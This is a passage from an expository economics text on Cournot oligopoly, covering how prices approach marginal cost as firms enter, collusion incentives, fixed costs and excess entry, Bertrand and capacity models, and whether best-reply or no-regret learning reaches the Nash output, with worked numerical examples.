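N appears in the formula because a firm that raises the price on its own must make the entire cut in sales. With five firms in the example, the price is 30 and total sales are 100. To raise the price by 1 per cent, or 0.3, one firm must sell 0.3 fewer units. That is 0.3 per cent of the market's sales but 1.5 per cent of the firm's own 20 units, so the firm faces an elasticity of 1.5. Its markup is 1/1.5, or two thirds of the price, which matches the margin of 20 on a price of 30. The textbook chapter *Cournot Oligopoly*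 states that competition leads to pricing "as if demand was more elastic".

The formula may seem to prove the limit theorem at a glance, since N is in the denominator. But ε can change as the price falls. On a straight demand curve, it gets smaller:

| Firms | Elasticity of demand | Markup as share of price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 119 | 0.09 | 9% |

At Cournot's mineral springs, where production costs nothing, a straight demand curve would have an elasticity of exactly 1/N in equilibrium with N springs. The markup, as a share of the price, would therefore be 100 per cent with any number of springs, even as the price fell towards zero. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the markup falls in proportion to 1/N. With an elasticity of 1, two firms charge twice their marginal cost and ten firms charge 11 per cent more than theirs.

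### Adding firms or enlarging the market

So far, the number of firms has grown while the buyers have stayed the same, but we can also let the number of buyers grow in proportion to the number of firms. Suppose there are N identical towns, each with one firm and the demand curve price = 130 − Q. While the towns are isolated, each firm is a monopolist that makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 3,600. When a road connects the towns, they become one market with N firms. N times as many buyers now share each extra unit, so it lowers the price only 1/N as much, and the demand curve becomes price = 130 − Q/N.

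In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, Green (1982) calls markets built from copies in this way "replica markets". Daughety cites work from 1978 and 1987 by William Novshek and Hugo Sonnenschein on whole economies, in which Cournot equilibria come arbitrarily close to the Walrasian equilibrium when the economy is suitably replicated.

In the linear game, replacing b with b/N leaves the Nash price at c + A/(N + 1), because the price does not depend on b. The theorem therefore holds in both the fixed and the enlarged market, with the same price for any given number of firms. In the fixed market, the margin b × q vanishes because each firm's output shrinks towards zero, while an extra unit still lowers the price by b. In the enlarged market, each firm's output grows from 60 towards 120 units, and the margin vanishes because an extra unit has less and less effect on the price.

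Serrano finds the fixed-market version unconvincing because it makes each firm tiny in absolute terms as well as relative to the market. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain why large firms in a huge market behave almost like price-takers. But the fixed market is the right comparison for judging the effect of one more entrant in a country with a given number of buyers.

He also gives an example in which the theorem fails. The highest price any buyer would pay rises in proportion to N, so the demand curve is price = Na − Q. As N grows, each firm's output approaches a units. An extra unit always lowers the price by 1, so the margin approaches a instead of zero. With a equal to 130 and a unit cost of 10, the margin rises from 60 with one firm to nearly 130 with many. The market grows here because buyers will pay more, and demand rises enough with each new firm to sustain the margin.

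### The dilemma with many firms

The theorem applies to firms that each play a best reply, so it does not rule out collusion among a large number of firms. In the fixed market, the most profitable total output is 60 units for any N. In the enlarged market it is 60 units per firm, so each colluding firm produces what it would have produced if the road had never been built. The collusive price is 70 in both markets.

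| Firms | Nash profit, fixed market | Collusive profit, fixed market | Nash profit, enlarged market | Collusive profit, enlarged market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 400 | 720 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| 11 | 100 | 327 | 1,100 | 3,600 |
| 119 | 1 | 30 | 119 | 3,600 |

Measured by r, the ratio of collusive to Nash profit, the dilemma worsens at the same rate in both markets. The ratio grows roughly as N/4 and reaches about 30 with 119 firms. But in the fixed market, each firm's monetary gain from collusion peaks at 324 with four firms and falls to about 29 with 119, because each firm's share of the monopoly profit shrinks. If arranging a cartel or risking a fine costs each firm 50, the 119 firms have no incentive to collude. In the enlarged market, the gain keeps rising, from 400 with two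 firms to 3,481 with 119.

Most theory predicts that cartels become less likely as the number of firms rises. But Coleff and Rubbini (2025) argue that the incentive to collude can increase, because competitive profits fall faster than collusive ones as firms enter. They suggest that this helps to explain cartels with many members. In the linear game, collusive profits also rise relative to competitive ones as firms enter, but so does the temptation to cheat.

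Cheating is also harder to notice when there are many firms. Suppose 119 firms in the enlarged market each make 60 units and one of them doubles its output to 120. The price drops by only about 0.5, but the cheater's profit almost doubles, from 3,600 to about 7,140. An ordinary change in demand could easily hide such a small price drop. Green shows that firms in a market with many participants are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless extraordinarily precise information is available.

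Even if every firm's output is public, the threat of returning to the Nash output becomes too weak to deter cheating once there are enough firms, because the profit from cheating, 3,600 × r in the enlarged market, grows without limit. According to *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984), the folk theorem holds for a growing number of Cournot firms only if demand grows at the same rate and the Cournot price stays below the highest possible marginal cost. The linear game fails the cost condition because its marginal cost is always below the Cournot price.

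A limit on capacity has much the same effect as a steep rise in marginal cost. Suppose no firm in the enlarged market can make more than 120 units a year. The Nash equilibrium does not change, since each firm already makes less than that, but a cheater can gain at most 3,600, however many firms there are. If all outputs are public, the threat of a permanent return to the Nash output sustains full collusion among any number of firms with a discount factor of 0.6. The same market therefore has a Nash price that approaches marginal cost, in line with the limit theorem, and a collusive equilibrium with a price of 70.

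That calculation assumes that every firm is sure the others are rational and will follow the plan. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, drop this assumption and let some players always take the same action, with nobody knowing in advance how many will do so. They find that industry profits in the repeated linear Cournot game converge to zero as the number of firms grows, even if the firms become more and more patient.

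This is because a rational firm can copy the stubborn ones. If each of 119 firms has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, six stubborn firms are about as likely as five. When a rational firm copies five stubborn firms, its rivals see exactly what they would have seen with six. They cannot punish it without also punishing whenever six firms really are stubborn, which happens often. The argument works even if every firm can see what all the others produce. It requires real uncertainty about the number of stubborn firms, so it does not apply if everyone knows that there are none.

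## When more firms do and do not bring competition

In the linear game, firms pay nothing to enter the market and all have the same production costs. Real firms often have to pay for a factory before they can sell anything, some have lower costs than others, and many choose prices instead of quantities. Fixed costs and cost differences can keep the price above marginal cost even when any firm is free to enter. Price-setting can bring the price down to marginal cost with only two firms.

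### Costs that rise or fall with output

Cournot thought his theorem required marginal cost to rise with output. If the price equals marginal cost, a producer sells every unit for what the last one cost to make. When marginal cost is falling, the last unit is the cheapest, so the producer's receipts do not cover total cost. Cournot wrote that in such trades "the effect of monopoly is not wholly extinct".

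Uchiyama credits R. J. Ruffin with showing in 1971 that the theorem holds for identical firms without fixed costs. Amir (2001), in *Market Structure, Scale Economies and Industry Performance*, states Ruffin's result in terms of average cost (total cost divided by output). As more firms enter, the Cournot equilibrium approaches the perfectly competitive one if average cost never falls as output grows, but not if it keeps falling.

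Suppose making q units costs a firm 10q + q²/2, so its marginal cost is 10 + q. With the usual demand, price = 130 − Q, each of N firms makes 120/(N + 2) units. That number is also the gap between the price and the firm's marginal cost, and it approaches zero as N grows.

If the cost is instead 10q − 0.05q², larger firms produce slightly more cheaply. The price still approaches 10 as firms enter, because 10 is the marginal cost of a very small firm. But the market does not approach perfect competition, since a price-taker who could sell at 10 would want to expand without limit. Total surplus peaks at about 7,220 with 17 firms and then declines towards 7,200, a fall of less than 0.3 per cent, because additional firms split the output into smaller batches that cost more per unit. Amir proves that even the slightest economies of scale eventually make surplus fall as firms enter.

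Stronger economies of scale can even make the price rise when a firm enters. Amir and Val Lambson showed in 2000 that entry lowers the price if the price falls faster with output than marginal cost does, and raises it if marginal cost falls faster. Suppose q units cost 90q − 0.6q², so marginal cost falls by 1.2 with each unit while the price falls by only 1. A single firm makes 50 units and charges 80. Two equal firms make about 22 units each and charge about 86, because each unit costs much more to make at that smaller scale.

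This result probably matters little in practice. If one firm already makes 50 units, a newcomer's best reply is to produce nothing, so the market also has an equilibrium with a single active seller. Amir notes that the equilibrium with equal firms is unstable when costs fall this fast.

### How a fixed cost stops entry

A fixed cost makes average cost fall as output rises, even if marginal cost is constant, because the fixed cost is spread over more units. Suppose that each firm in the running example must pay 400 to enter and does so if it expects at least to break even. With five firms, each earns 400 before paying the fixed cost, so it just breaks even. With six, each would earn about 294 and lose money. Entry therefore stops at five firms, and the price stays at 30, which is 20 above marginal cost.

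We can find the gap for any fixed cost F without working out the number of firms. If entry continues until profit is zero, each firm's margin times its output equals F. In a Cournot equilibrium, the margin also equals b × q, so output is the margin divided by b. Putting this into the first condition gives margin²/b = F, or

price − marginal cost = √(bF)

In the example, this is √400 = 20. Because the number of firms must be whole, the actual gap may be somewhat larger, but not smaller. The gap shrinks only with the square root of the fixed cost, so reducing the fixed cost from 400 to 100 halves the gap to 10 and makes room for 11 firms.

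A larger market has a similar effect. If a road connects a hundred of the identical towns described earlier, b falls from 1 to 0.01 and the gap falls from 20 to 2. The combined market has room for 59 firms, each making 200 units. The number of buyers rises a hundredfold, but the number of firms rises less than twelvefold, because competition lowers the margin and each firm has to sell more to cover its fixed cost.

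The limit theorem therefore still holds with fixed costs if we let the market grow instead of just adding firms. William Novshek proved a result of this kind in 1980 for identical firms with a U-shaped average cost curve, which falls at first and later rises. A firm's efficient scale is the output at which its average cost is lowest. Novshek showed that Cournot equilibria with free entry approach perfect competition as the efficient scale shrinks relative to demand.

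Novshek (1983), in *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, extended this to average cost curves of almost any shape and to firms that differ from one another. He showed that once firms are small enough, some firm could raise its profit by changing its own output if total output were not close to the competitive level.

How quickly the market becomes competitive depends on the cost curve. Suppose firms shrink to a hundredth of their former size relative to the market. With a fixed cost and constant marginal cost, Novshek's limit on the gap between actual and competitive output falls to about a tenth of its former value, as in the example with the towns. If average cost is U-shaped, the limit falls to about a hundredth.

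Every firm has to become small, however, for the market to approach perfect competition. Novshek gives an example in which one firm does not. The demand curve is price = 3 − Q, and all the other firms have rising marginal costs and shrink as their number grows. The remaining firm has a constant unit cost of 1 and could supply the whole market at a price of 1. In the limit, it makes two thirds of a unit, the small firms together make another two thirds, and the price is 5/3. The large firm therefore still sells above its unit cost, however many small firms there are.

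### Free entry can bring too many firms

The five firms that enter the running example each pay a fixed cost of 400 to start up, or 2,000 in total. Even if their competition lowers the price, it may not be worth that much.

| Firms | Price | Consumer surplus | Total profit after fixed costs | Total surplus after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 5,600 |
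| 3 | 40 | 4,050 | 1,500 | 5,550 |
| 4 | 34 | 4,608 | 704 | 5,312 |
| 5 | 30 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Total surplus is highest with two firms. With five firms, it is no higher than under monopoly, though buyers now get all of it.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why firms keep entering after the first two. An entrant compares its own profit with its fixed cost, but some of that profit comes from sales that existing firms would otherwise have made. They call this the business-stealing effect. In the example, a third firm produces 30 units, but the other two each cut their output from 40 units to 30, so total output rises by only 10. The entrant gains 500 after its fixed cost and the buyers gain 850, but the two existing firms lose 1,400 between them, which leaves a net loss of 50.

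We can work out the best number of firms from the total surplus, which is A²/(2b) × (1 − 1/(N + 1)²) − NF. Treating N as a continuous number and setting the slope to zero gives

(best number + 1)³ = A²/(bF)

whereas free entry gives

(free-entry number + 1)² = A²/(bF)

The cube becomes a square because the entrant counts profit it takes from other firms. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that seven firms enter if the best number is three, and 26 enter if it is eight.

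The excess is less serious than it appears from these numbers, because it is greatest when the fixed cost is low and each extra firm adds little to total cost. With a fixed cost of 1, free entry brings 119 firms to the running example when 23 would be best. The 96 extra firms reduce total surplus by only about 84, just over 1 per cent of the 7,200 available without fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the loss vanishes as the fixed cost approaches zero, provided that the price approaches marginal cost as the number of firms grows.

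Free entry can also bring too few firms, though in their model the shortfall is never more than one firm. If the fixed cost in the example were 4,000, nobody would enter, because even a monopolist would earn only 3,600 before paying it. Yet one firm would create a surplus of 5,400, so its entry would leave society 1,400 better off after the fixed cost.

Collusion makes the problem of excess entry much worse. Suppose that all entrants join a cartel that charges 70 and shares the profit of 3,600. With a fixed cost of 400 each, firms enter until there are nine and fixed costs use up the whole profit. Buyers still pay the monopoly price, and total surplus is only 1,800.

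Mankiw and Whinston conclude that a tax on entry, such as a licence fee, would raise total surplus in the linear Cournot market. Buyers would have good reason to oppose it, because going from five firms to two gains the firms 2,400 but costs the buyers 1,800. Buyers would benefit only if they received more than 1,800 of the firms' gain. A government would also have to know the firms' fixed costs fairly well to set the right fee.

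The argument also assumes that all firms sell the same good. When products differ, an entrant adds variety, and buyers value that variety at more than they pay for it. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect can outweigh business stealing and lead to too little entry. Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero (2012), in *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*, point out that the argument assumes identical costs as well. If an efficient newcomer takes sales from a high-cost firm, those units cost less to make, so society gains as well as the newcomer.

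Business stealing requires existing firms to produce less when another enters. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the excess-entry result to firms with limited economies of scale. They also found that if entry leads existing firms to produce more, free entry always brings too few firms.

### Unequal costs

When firms have different unit costs, a lower price no longer guarantees higher total surplus. Each firm's margin still equals b × q, so the firm with the lowest cost sells the most. But a higher-cost firm can stay in the market as long as the price covers its unit cost.

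Suppose that two firms with a unit cost of 10 face the usual demand, and a third firm with a unit cost of 40 enters. The price falls from 50 to 47.5, and total output rises from 80 to 82.5 units. The entrant makes 7.5 units, while the efficient firms cut their combined output by 5. Buyers gain about 203 and the entrant gains about 56, but the efficient firms lose about 388, so total surplus falls by about 128. Business stealing reduces surplus here even though there are no fixed costs, because it shifts some production to a less efficient firm.

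Suppose a single firm with a unit cost of 10 competes with a growing number of firms whose unit cost is 50. The price approaches 50, which is marginal cost for all the firms but one. The efficient firm makes 40 units and the others together make another 40. The others' 40 units cost 1,600 more than they would if the efficient firm made them. A further 800 is lost because buyers who would pay between 10 and 50 go without. The total loss is 2,400, a third of the maximum surplus of 7,200.

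Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no Cournot market with a straight demand curve can do worse than this, even if the firms' costs differ. The equilibrium always keeps at least two thirds of the maximum surplus. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2011), in *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand*, restate this bound for firms that have no fixed costs and whose marginal cost never falls as output rises. They also cite Luis Corchón, who found that for a family of demand curves, the worst case is one efficient firm sharing the market with infinitely many inefficient ones.

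A large number of sellers is poor evidence that a market is efficient. It also matters whether the most efficient producers are small and whether their rivals can produce at a similar cost.

### Curved demand

A demand curve can also be convex, meaning steep at high prices and flat at low ones. Demand has this shape when a few buyers would pay a great deal and many others would pay only slightly more than the good costs to make.

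Tsitsiklis and Xu bound the welfare loss using the ratio of the demand curve's slope at the Cournot equilibrium to its average slope between the equilibrium and the efficient output. When demand is a straight line, the ratio is 1 and the equilibrium achieves at least two thirds of the maximum welfare. As the ratio grows, this guaranteed share falls towards zero.

The running example shows how such large losses can happen. Suppose that demand is unchanged until total output reaches 80, but beyond that point

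price = 10 + 1,600/(Q − 40)

This curve joins the original line smoothly at a price of 50. If one firm makes 40 units, the other earns 1,600 from any output of 40 or more, because its margin falls in inverse proportion to what it sells. It therefore has no reason to produce more than 40, and the old equilibrium remains, with a surplus of 6,400. But the buyers in the long tail are all willing to pay more than 10. Raising total output to 40,040 units would add about 11,050 to the surplus, and serving more buyers would increase it without limit.

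These results bound the worst-case loss but do not estimate the loss in a typical market. Judging whether a large loss is likely requires knowing how many people would buy at prices well below the current one, and market data rarely cover such prices. Tsitsiklis and Xu even find a case with convex demand in which a monopolist's output gives a higher total surplus than a Cournot equilibrium.

### Firms that set prices

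Bertrand objected to the assumption that firms choose quantities. Suppose the two firms in the running example choose prices instead, buyers go to the cheaper firm, and each firm can make as many units as it likes. If both charge the Cournot price of 50, they sell 40 units each and earn 1,600 each. A firm that charges 49 takes all the buyers, sells 81 units and earns 3,159. Its rival then does better by charging 48, and undercutting remains profitable at every price above cost.

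The only equilibrium is for both firms to charge 10. A firm that raised its price would sell nothing, and one that lowered it would make a loss. Two firms are therefore enough for perfect competition, and adding more makes no difference. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because few real markets with two sellers look so competitive.

A fixed cost reverses the result. If entering costs 400, a second firm would earn no margin and lose the 400, so it stays out and the first firm charges the monopoly price of 70. Mankiw and Whinston use a similar example to show how much surplus can be lost when one firm stays out. Here, a second firm would raise total surplus after fixed costs from 5,000 to 6,400.

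| How firms behave after entry | Firms that enter | Price | Total surplus after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They set prices | 1 | 70 | 5,000 |
| They choose quantities | 5 | 30 | 5,000 |
| They form a cartel | 9 | 70 | 1,800 |

Fiercer competition among a given number of firms can thus lead to a higher price, because firms that expect fierce competition do not enter.

### Choosing capacity first

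David Kreps and José Scheinkman published the best-known defence of Cournot against Bertrand in 1983. They agreed that firms set prices, but assumed that firms must first build production capacity. In their model, two firms choose their capacities simultaneously, see each other's choice, and then set prices. If the firms have identical costs, the result is the Cournot outcome.

Suppose each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, and production up to capacity is then free. If each firm has built 40 units of capacity, both charge 50 and sell everything they can make. Neither firm would gain by cutting its price, because it could not serve any more buyers. Raising the price to 51 would reduce a firm's sales to 39 units and its revenue from 2,000 to 1,989.

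Building more does not pay either. If one firm builds 45 units instead of 40, the price falls to 45 and its profit, after paying for the capacity, is 1,575 instead of 1,600. Building still more would not raise its expected revenue above the 2,025 it already gets from 45 units. The two firms therefore settle on 40 units each, as they would if they chose quantities and left the price to the market.

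On this view, the "quantity" in Cournot's model stands for capacity, and the model suits industries in which capacity takes a long time to change. It works less well if a firm can expand quickly to undercut a rival, or if it cannot see how much capacity its rivals have built.

The result also depends on which buyers the cheaper firm serves before it runs out. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed efficient rationing, in which the buyers who value the good most are served first. If the cheaper firm instead serves a random selection of those willing to buy, some buyers who value the good highly are left for its rival. In the example, suppose one firm charges 50 and the other raises its price to 65. Half of the buyers who would pay 65 have not yet been served, so the second firm sells 32.5 units and takes in about 2,113, more than the 2,000 it would get at 50. The Cournot price is then no longer an equilibrium,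 even with Cournot capacities. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere examined alternatives to efficient rationing in a 1986 article.

Unequal costs cause another difficulty. Deneckere and Kovenock (1988), in *Capacity-Constrained Price Competition when Unit Costs Differ*, found that a firm with lower costs may prefer to price its rival out of the market. Suppose capacity is free, and one firm pays 10 to make a unit while the other pays 40. In the Cournot equilibrium, they make 50 and 20 units, the price is 60 and the efficient firm earns 2,500. If the efficient firm instead builds enough capacity for 90 units and charges 40, its rival cannot profitably match the price, and the efficient firm earns 2,700. A Cournot firm cannot do this, because the market price always adjusts until its rival has sold everything it made.

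When costs are equal, the defence extends to more than two firms under a slightly different rule. In *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield Cournot outcomes*, n identical firms first build capacity, and each then names a price at which it is willing to sell all of its capacity. The paper shows that every equilibrium in which no firm chooses at random produces the Cournot outcome.

*Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly in Large Markets* (Allen and Hellwig, 1986) proves a limit theorem for firms that have limited capacity and choose only their prices. In equilibrium, these firms may have to set prices at random, because any predictable price would give a rival a reason to change its own. As the number of firms grows, prices concentrate around the perfectly competitive one. A firm may still occasionally charge a monopoly price, with a probability that approaches zero but never reaches it.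 Convergence to perfect competition therefore does not depend on Cournot's assumption that firms choose quantities, although its speed may.

### Limit theorems for whole economies

All these models cover a single market and take the rest of the economy as given. But a change in the price of oil, for instance, alters oil owners' incomes and the demand for other fuels. Sellers also buy other goods, so they care about more than one price.

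Economists have therefore looked for limit theorems that cover all markets at once. Tsitsiklis and Xu trace this work back to a 1972 paper by Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jean-Philippe Vial, which came before Novshek and Sonnenschein's results. The benchmark is a Walras allocation, in which every trader gets the goods they would choose if they took prices as given, and supply equals demand for every good.

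For example, *Noncooperative oligopoly in markets with a continuum of traders* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy with some large traders, who can influence prices, and a continuum of small ones, who cannot. Each trader starts with a stock of goods and offers quantities of some of them in exchange for others, such as ten sacks of wheat for wine. Prices then adjust so that the total value of what traders offer for each good equals the value of the amount of that good on offer.

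To make the economy more competitive, Busetto and colleagues replace each large trader with n identical copies, each 1/n of the original size, and leave the small traders unchanged. An owner of a large stock of wine might become two owners with half as much each, then three with a third each, while the total stock stays the same. This is close to Cournot's procedure, since he added proprietors without adding buyers.

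They prove that as n grows, the Cournot–Nash equilibria have a limit point that is a Walras allocation of the original economy. The equilibria keep coming arbitrarily close to a limit point, but they need not settle there. If the economy has several Walras allocations, for example, the equilibria could alternate between being near one and being near another.

Busetto and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2017, but it put restrictive conditions on the large traders. For instance, at least two of them had to own some of every good. The new version puts conditions on the small traders instead. Some of them must own only one good and want at least a little of another at any price, as when people who own only wheat always want some wine. Such links must connect all the goods, directly or through other goods. They keep every price above zero, because demand for a free good would grow without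 limit.

The small traders also take prices as given in equilibrium. This does not have to be assumed, because each is too small to change any price. As the large traders' copies shrink, the large traders come to behave in almost the same way.

The theorem concerns an exchange economy, in which people trade existing goods and produce nothing. Dividing one owner's wine between two people therefore costs nothing, whereas splitting a factory in two may require buying a second set of machines.

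## Whether best replies lead firms to the Nash output

The limit theorem describes the price when every firm is playing a best reply, but not how firms come to do so. In the simplest process, each firm plays a best reply to what its rivals produced last year. In the linear game, this leads two firms to the Nash output but drives four or more firms away from it. Adding firms therefore brings the equilibrium closer to perfect competition but makes it harder to reach by this process.

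### Replying to last year's output

Cournot considered firms that react to their rivals' previous output, and proved that two such firms converge to the equilibrium (Shi and Zhang, 2019, *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*). In the running example, a firm's best reply is 60 minus half of its rivals' total output. Suppose every firm starts at 20 units.

| Output of each firm | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
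|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Year 3 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Year 4 | 42.5 | 40 | 37.5 |
| Year 5 | 38.75 | 20 | 3.75 |
| *Nash output* | 40 | 30 | 24 |

When all firms simultaneously choose their best replies to the others' previous outputs, two firms converge to the Nash output of 40 each. Three firms alternate indefinitely between 20 and 40 each, and the price swings between the monopoly price of 70 and the unit cost of 10. With four firms, the swings grow.

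To see why, suppose that every firm makes e units more than its Nash output. Each then faces (N − 1)e more units from its rivals than it would in equilibrium. A firm cuts half a unit for each unit its rivals add, so next year each firm makes (N − 1)e/2 less than its Nash output. Each year therefore multiplies a common error by

−(N − 1)/2

This factor is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three, −3/2 for four and −59 for 119. If each of the 119 firms made 1.01 units instead of the Nash output of 1, each would make 0.41 the next year and almost 36 the year after.

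The result is usually named after R. D. Theocharis, who published it in 1960, but the Swedish economist Tord Palander had stated it in 1939. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, quote his remark that with linear demand and constant marginal costs, equilibria become unstable "as soon as the number of competitors exceeds three". Palander wrote in Swedish, which may be why Theocharis rediscovered the result independently.

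Differences between firms' outputs don't prevent convergence, because they halve each year. A firm that makes ten units more than another faces ten fewer units from its rivals, so the next year it makes only five more. Three firms that start at 10, 30 and 50 units go to 20, 30 and 40, then to 25, 30 and 35. They converge because their total equals the Nash total of 90 from the start. Firms that started at random would have no chance of hitting that total exactly.

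The swings cannot grow forever, because output cannot fall below zero. After making 3.75 units each, the four firms make about 54 each, then nothing, and then alternate between 60 each and nothing. Cánovas and colleagues prove that five or more identical firms always end up alternating between zero and the monopoly output unless they start at exactly the Nash total. When the four firms make 60 units each, the price is zero and each firm loses 600. Managers are unlikely to keep making this mistake every second year.

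### Reasoning instead of trial and error

Perhaps firms could find the equilibrium by reasoning about each other before they produce anything. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, asked which outputs a rational firm might choose if it knows only that its rivals are rational, that they know the same of it, and so on. He deleted every output that is never a best reply, then repeated the step with the outputs that remained until he could delete no more.

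In the running example, no firm would make more than 60 units, since that is the best reply to rivals that make nothing. With two firms, the best replies to outputs between 0 and 60 lie between 30 and 60. The best replies to those lie between 30 and 45, and the next two rounds narrow the range to 37.5–45 and then 37.5–41.25. Continuing in this way rules out every output except the Nash output of 40.

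With three firms, the same reasoning rules out no further outputs after the first step, as Battigalli (2023) notes in his lecture slides *Rationalizability*. If two rivals each make between 0 and 60 units, their combined output is between 0 and 120, and the third firm's best replies to those totals range from 60 down to 0. Bernheim shows that every output from zero to the monopoly level survives whenever there are three or more firms.

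A firm might produce nothing, for example, because it expects both rivals to make 60. It might expect this because it thinks each rival expects the others to produce nothing. Bernheim grants that such beliefs are extreme and perhaps improbable, but they are consistent with everyone being rational. Rationality alone therefore does not lead three firms to the Nash output in a single play. We also have to assume that each firm correctly predicts what the others will do.

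### Slower or staggered adjustment

The instability depends on all the firms moving fully to their best replies at once. If four firms start at 20 units each and move only halfway to their best replies every round, each firm's output goes to 25, then 23.75, then about 24.06, and soon settles at 24.

In *Cournot Models*, Szidarovszky, Smith and Rassenti give a general condition for partial adjustment to converge. For identical firms in the linear game, each must move less than 4/(N + 1) of the way to its best reply. This limit falls as the number of firms grows, from four fifths of the way for four firms to a thirtieth for 119.

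Firms don't need to be cautious if they adjust continuously, because each sees its rivals' changes before it has gone too far. Szidarovszky and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is then locally stable for any number of firms, meaning that firms return to it after a small disturbance. In the linear game, the error common to all firms shrinks at a rate proportional to N + 1, so it shrinks faster when there are more firms, because the strong combined reaction that makes yearly adjustment unstable speeds up convergence here.

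In his 1962 work on stability, Frank Hahn required outputs to be strategic substitutes, as they always are in the linear game. Börgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, say that many later treatments of the Cournot model adopted his condition.

Continuous adjustment poorly describes a farmer who plants once a year. It also requires up-to-date information, and Szidarovszky and colleagues find that delays in learning about the market can make the equilibrium unstable again and may produce lasting cycles.

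Firms can also avoid overshooting by moving at different times. In the linear game, the expression

A × Q − b × (sum of squared outputs) − b × (sum of the products of each pair of outputs)

changes by exactly as much as a firm's profit whenever that firm alone changes its output. Game theorists call such an expression a potential. We can picture it as a hill with its only peak at the Nash outputs. Firms that take turns to play best replies all climb this hill, whereas four firms that move together overshoot the top.

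In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) describe a related result from their earlier work. The process converges to the equilibrium if, in every period, each firm has some chance, however small, of having to keep its old output.

*On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies markets that combine short-sighted firms, which reply to last period's output, with rational ones. In the running example, a single firm that correctly foresees its rivals' total output offsets half of any deviation of that total from its Nash level. Five short-sighted firms would diverge on their own, but they converge when this firm is added.

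### Smaller firms and larger markets

Puu (2008), in *On the Stability of Cournot Equilibrium when the Number of Competitors Increases*, objects to the way Theocharis added firms. With constant marginal cost, any firm could supply the whole market, so Theocharis compares a few potentially huge firms with many. Puu instead divides a fixed industry capacity among the firms, so each becomes smaller as their number grows. In this model, a firm's production cost rises without limit as it approaches its capacity.

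He assumes that buyers spend a fixed sum on the good whatever its price. With this demand and constant marginal costs, the equilibrium becomes unstable at five firms instead of four. With shrinking capacities, it is stable for any number of identical firms that make a profit, because instability would require the industry's fixed costs to exceed four thirds of buyers' total spending on the good.

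A capacity limit alone does not guarantee that best replies lead to the Nash output. If four firms in the running example could make at most 30 units each, they would still alternate between 15 and 30. In Puu's model, marginal cost rises well before firms reach the limit, which makes each firm react less to its rivals.

Rising marginal cost does not guarantee stability either. If marginal cost in the running example is 10 + 2q and every firm's output starts off by the same amount, each round of best replies multiplies that error by −(N − 1)/4, so five firms never settle down and six diverge. But if the number of buyers grows with the number of firms, as in the identical towns joined by a road, the factor is −(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)). Its size is always less than 1/2, so any number of firms converge.

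Börgers and Janssen generalise this to markets in which marginal cost rises and the numbers of buyers and firms grow together. When such a market is large enough, both best replies and the repeated deletion of outputs lead to the Nash equilibrium if and only if the "cobweb" process is stable. In that process, producers expect last year's price to continue and choose their output accordingly.

With a marginal cost of 10 + 2q, if the price is 10 too high, each firm makes five extra units and next year's price is 5 too low. The errors halve each year, so the cobweb is stable. If marginal cost rose by only 0.5 per unit, each firm would make 20 extra units and the next price would be 20 too low, so the errors would double each year. With a constant unit cost, price-takers produce as much as they can whenever the price is even slightly above cost, so the cobweb is always unstable. Bernheim's result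 for three or more firms fits this pattern, although Börgers and Janssen stress that it does not formally follow from theirs.

### Learning without regret

Firms might learn from experience without using best replies. A firm's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by producing the best fixed output in every period, given what its rivals produced. A learning method is called no-regret if the firm's average regret per period shrinks to zero over time.

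The three firms that alternate between 20 and 40 units do not meet this standard. They each earn 1,200 in one year and nothing in the next, an average of 600. A firm that made 30 units every year while its two rivals alternated would have averaged 900.

In *On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games*, Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) prove that when all firms in a linear Cournot game use no-regret learning, each firm's average output approaches its Nash output and its average profit approaches its Nash profit. The firms need not all use the same no-regret method.

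The argument assumes that the price never falls to zero. For any given output of its own, a firm's profit then falls by the same amount for each unit its rivals add. The best fixed output in hindsight is therefore the best reply to the rivals' average output, and a firm without regret earns at least as much as that reply would have earned. But because the joint profit curve is an arch, the firms together cannot earn more on average than they would have by making their average outputs every year. Both statements can hold only if the average outputs are best replies to one another.

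However, firms can average the Nash output without ever producing it. If the Nash output is 30 units per firm, for example, three firms that each alternate between 20 and 40 units will average 30. Nadav and Piliouras (2010), in *No regret learning in oligopolies*, prove the stronger result that, under natural assumptions, the day-to-day market also converges to the Nash equilibrium when firms have no regret. If these firms set prices instead of quantities, they can sustain a wide range of positive average profits.

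Shi and Zhang extend the day-to-day result to demand curves that get steeper as output rises. Firms may still depart from the Nash output, but in a shrinking share of periods. For example, an algorithm could shut the firm down in periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without accumulating significant regret.

How fast firms converge to the Nash output depends on what they can observe. One standard algorithm uses only the firm's own profit, and reducing its guaranteed bound on the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many periods. If firms also know how a small change in output would affect their profit, another algorithm achieves the same reduction with only 100 times as many periods.

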